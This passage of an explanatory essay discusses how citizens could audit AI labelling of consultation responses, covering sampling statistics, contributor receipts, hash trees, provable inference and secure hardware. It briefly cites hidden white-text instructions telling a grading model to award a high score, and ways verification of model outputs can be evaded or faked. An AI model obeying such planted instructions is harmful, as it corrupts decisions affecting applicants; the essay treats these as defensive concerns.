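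The saving depends on how often the AI and the readers disagree. If they disagree on 15% of responses, with equal numbers in each direction, confirming a 55 to 45 split takes roughly 360 responses instead of 600. At 25% disagreement, the saving disappears. A ballot-comparison audit with the same margin takes about 62 ballots, because scanners and people almost always agree.

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. Its main advantage is that the estimate stays valid however bad the AI's labels are, though poor labels widen the margin of error. This guarantee requires a random sample and assumes the human labels are correct, so biased readers can still skew the estimate.

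Auditors of company accounts face a similar problem. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023), Shekhar, Xu and colleagues consider an auditor estimating what fraction of the money in a set of transactions is misstated. An AI system predicts which transactions are wrong. The auditor examines large or suspicious ones more often, corrects for this uneven sampling in the calculation, and can stop at any time, as in an election audit. Good predictions reduce the number of transactions the auditor has to examine, and the method learns to ignore useless predictions.

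Citizen auditors could borrow this last feature, which would remove the risk of the AI's labels making the audit longer. But an accountant can usually settle a disputed transaction with an invoice or a bank record, while auditors of a consultation have no equivalent document to show what a stranger meant by a sentence.

### Who chose the themes?

Even perfect labels can give a misleading picture if the list of themes is poor. Suppose 30% of responses mention cost and 20% mention safety. If officials split cost into "cost to households", "cost to businesses" and "cost to councils", with 10% each, safety becomes the most common theme. Every label could be right under either list, so an audit would confirm both rankings.

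Officials make such choices for good reasons. In the Scottish consultation, Consult proposed a single theme for all legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability. Officials split it into one theme for each because they needed that detail for their decisions. They reviewed short and long lists of themes with example responses, and an engineer revised the lists until everyone approved them. The officials found this exhausting, partly because they couldn't change the themes afterwards.

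Readers can detect some gaps in a list of themes if they have an option for responses that don't fit any of them. Reviewers used this option for about 4.5% of the disability benefits responses. In the Scottish test, reviewers added "Other" to 14% of responses, while Consult rarely used it. They later thought that Consult's original long list had covered most of these, and that they should have changed its themes less. In the Department for Transport's blind test, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified working on their own.

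But an option for missing themes doesn't show whether someone has divided or merged the themes unfairly. According to Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge University tried four ways of using AI to analyse 63 United Nations documents, found no technical criterion for choosing between them, and concluded that people have to decide. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* similarly argues that every summary determines which views become visible and which disappear, and that the people whose views it represents should be able to contest it.

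Citizens could test the choice of themes by proposing lists of their own. A rival count would once have meant months of reading, but Consult labelled the water responses in about two hours for £240. Officials could publish the AI's first long list, their edited version and a list from each of the main campaign groups, and run the count with each one. If cost comes first on every list, the choice of themes hardly matters. If it comes first only on the government's, reading more responses won't settle which list is better, and the official report should show both results.

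## Could contributors check that an AI summary counted what they said?

Auditors who read a random sample of responses may all misread the same joke, but the person who wrote it would not. If officials gave contributors receipts, as end-to-end verifiable voting gives voters, each contributor could check the label on their own response, which auditors might get wrong.

Contributors would need to confirm that officials recorded their responses as written and that the AI system labelled them fairly. Anyone could then check that the published totals follow from the labels. Judging whether a label is fair is the hard part, because a contributor writes sentences that someone has to interpret, while a voter picks a name from a list. A contributor's receipt can be simpler than a voter's, which needs encryption because it must not prove how they voted. A consultation has no such rule, so a plain code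 would do.

### A public list that anyone can add up

Suppose a council asks whether to close its high street to cars, and six people reply. Each of them gets a code. An AI system labels the replies, and the council publishes this list.

| Code | Response | AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| K31 | Close it. My children could walk to school. | In favour |
| P08 | Deliveries to my shop would have to stop. | Opposed |
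| R57 | Fine, as long as buses can get through. | In favour |
| T22 | Lovely, send every lorry past the hospital. | In favour |
| W90 | Cleaner air is worth a longer drive. | In favour |
| Z14 | No. The side streets are full already. | Opposed |

The council announces four in favour and two opposed, and anyone can confirm this by counting the labels. The contributor who wrote T22 looks up that code and finds their words recorded correctly but labelled as support. Once the council corrects the label, the count is three to three. If the contributor who wrote R57 also complains, arguing that support without a promise about buses is really opposition, and the council relabels that comment too, the plan loses by four to two.

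Receipts protect rare concerns better than samples do. A small sample would probably miss the five people in 10,000 who point out that a plan would close the only road to a hospital. If 20% of contributors look up their own responses, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five will see that their point was not assigned a theme.

When many people send the same letter, as in organised campaigns, officials could give two senders the same code, as they could with pseudonyms in an election, and fill the spare line in the published list with an invented response. Contributors can prevent this by adding a random word of their own, which officials print beside the response.

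### Confirming inclusion without publishing the responses

Some responses are too private to publish, but a hash tree lets contributors confirm that officials included theirs. Officials hash each response together with its label, then repeatedly combine the hashes in pairs until one code remains, and publish only that code.

A toy version uses two-digit numbers. Suppose four responses have the hashes 12, 45, 78 and 33. To combine two numbers, multiply the first by 3 and the second by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. The first pair gives 36 + 315 = 351, which becomes 51. The second gives 234 + 231 = 465, which becomes 65. Combining 51 and 65 gives 153 + 455 = 608, which becomes 08, and officials publish that number.

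The contributor who wrote the third response knows its hash, 78, and officials send them two more numbers, 33 and 51. The contributor combines 78 with 33 to get 65, then 51 with 65 to get 08, which matches. If officials had changed the label afterwards, so that the hash became 79, the final code would have been 29. Two-digit codes are easy to fake, but nobody knows how to fake the 64-character codes that real systems use. With 100,000 responses, each contributor would need 17 codes from officials, because doubling one 17 times gives 131,072. Each hash should also cover a random number that only the contributor and officials know. Otherwise, anyone could hash a short response such as "No" with each possible label and look for a match.

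Officials can also build the totals into the tree. Each pair then records how many responses beneath it are in favour and how many are opposed, and its hash covers both numbers. A contributor adds up these numbers on the way to the top and confirms that the announced total includes the label given to their response. The software must reject negative numbers for the same reason that an encrypted ballot must not hold minus one.

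Hiding the list of responses also hides fake ones. Contributors can confirm that their own responses were counted, but they can't tell whether officials or bots invented half of the others. With a public list, an outsider might notice thousands of near-identical entries.

### Proving which model produced the labels

Neither the list nor the tree shows where the labels came from. Officials could change some by hand, give the AI system harsher instructions for one side's responses, or run it ten times and keep the most convenient result. If they publish the model's fingerprint, the instructions and the seed for any random choices before they begin, a proof of computation could show that each label came from running that model on the corresponding response with those instructions.

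Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a prototype called FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). A provider publishes a code that fixes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each reply, which doesn't reveal the weights. In November 2026, two systems could do this for large models.

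| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used for each token | 32 billion parameters |
| Proving time, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The FlashProve figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the Sable figures come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). A token is a word or part of one. The proving times have different baselines, so they don't show which system is faster.

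Progress has been quick. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*). The only earlier proof for the model that Anthropic tested took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one chip.

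Suppose there are 100,000 responses and each, with its instructions, fills a 1,024-token request. One chip would need nearly eleven days to prove all the labels, and the proofs would take up about 1.9 terabytes. A contributor would need to check only one proof, which takes less than half a minute on an ordinary computer. Members of the public could roll dice to choose 60 proofs and check them in 17 minutes. If 5% of the labels had no valid proof, this check would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those labels.

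The cost would probably not stop a government. Multiplying Consult's £240 bill for the water review by 72 to 94 gives roughly £17,000 to £23,000, though the price of an AI service is only a rough guide to its computing cost. Access to the model is a bigger obstacle. According to DSIT, Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2025, and OpenAI keeps the weights private, so officials can't produce these proofs themselves. They would need a model with openly available weights or a provider willing to supply proofs.

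Solberg notes that, by default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply. That might be enough for a one-word label such as "opposed", but not for the topics and reasons that Consult also produces. Sable covers the whole reply, including any random choices. Its proofs leak some information about the run, so they suit openly available models and responses that officials are willing to publish.

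Both systems prove the computations of a slightly different model from the one people normally use. Ordinary AI software rounds its numbers in ways that vary with the equipment, so the designers convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version chooses the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that the two versions diverge on long texts and when two choices are nearly tied. In a consultation, near-ties would often occur on ambiguous responses. Officials could avoid a mismatch by using the whole-number version to produce the labels, but they would have to test its accuracy separately.

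Song's alternative leaves the original model unchanged and proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation were correct to within normal rounding. With the default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in a reply and still pass. The check would catch a provider that secretly used a cheaper model, but not an official who altered a label. If the model writes a fifty-word reason followed by a one-word label, changing the label alters about 2% of the reply. Song lists such small changes among the things the system doesn't prevent.

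A hash tree can also reduce the computation needed for checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a 2026 paper, describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the model's run and then reveals a small part of it. For a model with seven billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. But checking a small part gives weaker evidence about the whole run than a full proof does.

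A proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it. According to Pogorelec, FlashProve's developers don't promise that their paper, their formally verified protocol and the code that runs all match. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes bugs in the code behind a proof Google had published to show that it had an unusually efficient design for a quantum computation. Researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, exploited the bugs to produce a proof of an apparently better design that they didn't have. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claim was unaffected.

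### Signed reports from secure hardware

Officials could instead run the model on a chip with a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip measures the software loaded into that area and signs a report with a key the manufacturer put in the chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that running in the protected area slows a model with eight billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

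The faster method requires trusting the manufacturer and the chip. *πCreds* (2026) warns that attackers with physical access have extracted signing keys, which makes the reports worthless. In this case, the officials own or rent the computers, and they may be the people the contributor distrusts.

Bicakci designed something close to a contributor's receipt for grant applications. For each application, the chip signs a record that includes hashes of the original file and the cleaned text given to the model, codes for the model and scoring rules, and the result. The system also reports any hidden instructions it finds, such as white text telling the model to give a high score. An applicant could use the record to confirm that the model received the right file, but Bicakci stresses that the record doesn't certify that the decision was good.

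*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies the idea to one output based on many people's private inputs. The chip signs a commitment to each input, then a statement that the model produced the output from exactly those inputs. Contributors to a consultation could use this to confirm that the model had received their responses when it wrote the summary. They still couldn't tell whether their responses had affected it, because a model can receive 10,000 responses and write a summary based on the first hundred.

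### Outsiders rerun Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, already lets outsiders check much of how contributions become a published result. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code.

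Researchers have rerun the Community Notes algorithm several times. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) downloaded about 1.8 million notes and 150 million ratings, then ran their own copy of the algorithm to compare notes that users had requested with other notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) later used the unmodified code to recalculate scores from data on about 2.75 million notes.

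Checking old results is harder. A note can stop appearing on a post as new ratings arrive, and X doesn't publish the algorithm's past estimates for each note and rater. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reconstructed those estimates week by week with code from December 2022, but warns that the system X ran may have differed in some details.

Outsiders have also challenged the rule itself. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings in which a minority deliberately marked down helpful notes. It argues that biased or dishonest raters can distort what people see, even when the algorithm works as designed. Rerunning the algorithm can't answer that objection, but the researchers needed the published code to test it.

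A government could publish the responses it receives and its labelling code in the same way, but the results would be harder to reproduce. Community Notes raters choose from fixed options, so nobody has to interpret what they meant. With an AI system, two runs on the same responses may differ even if nobody has cheated. If a count showed a ten-point lead, a rerun that moved the total by one point would still be reassuring. But rerunning a written summary might produce different sentences throughout, and nobody could tell from this whether officials had altered the original.

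Some deliberation tools, such as Jigsaw's Sensemaker, link parts of a summary to people's statements. To check that their own statement was counted, a contributor needs links from it to the themes it counted towards and any sentence that cites it. The same data could provide these links.

### When a contributor disputes a label

Contributors who find a wrong label need someone to complain to. DSIT wrote in 2025 that Consult had no appeals process because it made no decisions. Civil servants could edit its labels, but members of the public had to complain to the department running the consultation.

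Officials can avoid many disputes by asking people to tick "in favour" or "opposed" when they submit a response. The AI system would then be needed only for the themes. If people write without ticking a box, officials could show them the label the system assigned and invite corrections before announcing any totals. If the totals came first and the count was close, whoever wrote R57 would be strongly tempted to reinterpret the remark about buses.

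If the author and officials still disagree, readers nominated by both sides could label the response without seeing the AI's label or the complaint. They should judge only what the person wrote, using rules published in advance. They might misread a sarcastic response, but if they considered the author's later explanation, people could use complaints to change their answers after the deadline.

Complaints can reveal a bias even when few people check. Suppose 100,000 people are evenly split on a plan, but the AI system labels 12% of supporters as opponents and only 2% of opponents as supporters. It reports that 55% are opposed. If 2% of each side look up their labels, about 120 supporters and 20 opponents will find mistakes. That imbalance would be a good reason to audit a random sample.

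Officials shouldn't rely on complaints alone to correct the total, because one side may be better organised. Suppose the AI system counts 1,000 responses from each side as support for the other, so the errors cancel out. If one campaign gets 500 of these errors corrected and the other only 50, the lead shifts by 900 responses towards the first campaign. A random sample avoids this problem because the auditors select which responses to read.

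### Privacy and the people who never look

A response can reveal who wrote it even after the name is removed, for example if the writer mentions being the only pharmacist in a village. If officials delete that sentence, the writer can no longer confirm from the list that officials counted the full text. Publishing a hash of the original beside the edited version lets the writer check this, provided they kept an exact copy and the random number used in the hash.

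Plain receipts also expose contributors to pressure that encrypted receipts prevent. An employer who obtains a worker's code can read what the worker said about the industry. Keeping the list private doesn't help, since the employer can instead demand that the worker hand over the response and the codes from the hash tree. Officials could let people decline a receipt, but those with the most to fear would be the most likely to decline, and they would then be unable to check whether their responses were counted.

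Few people may look up their responses, just as few voters check their receipts. If 5% of the 1,605 people who used the water review's online form (about 80 people) had looked, and officials had left out 50 of the form responses, there would have been about an 8% chance that nobody noticed. Campaign organisers could check the campaign letters on behalf of their supporters, and a simple program could confirm that identical letters had received the same label.

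Checking could be easier in a consultation than in an election. Officials could email each contributor the response they recorded and the label they gave it, so contributors would read a message instead of typing in a code. But officials would need everyone's address, and people who want to stay anonymous may not give one.
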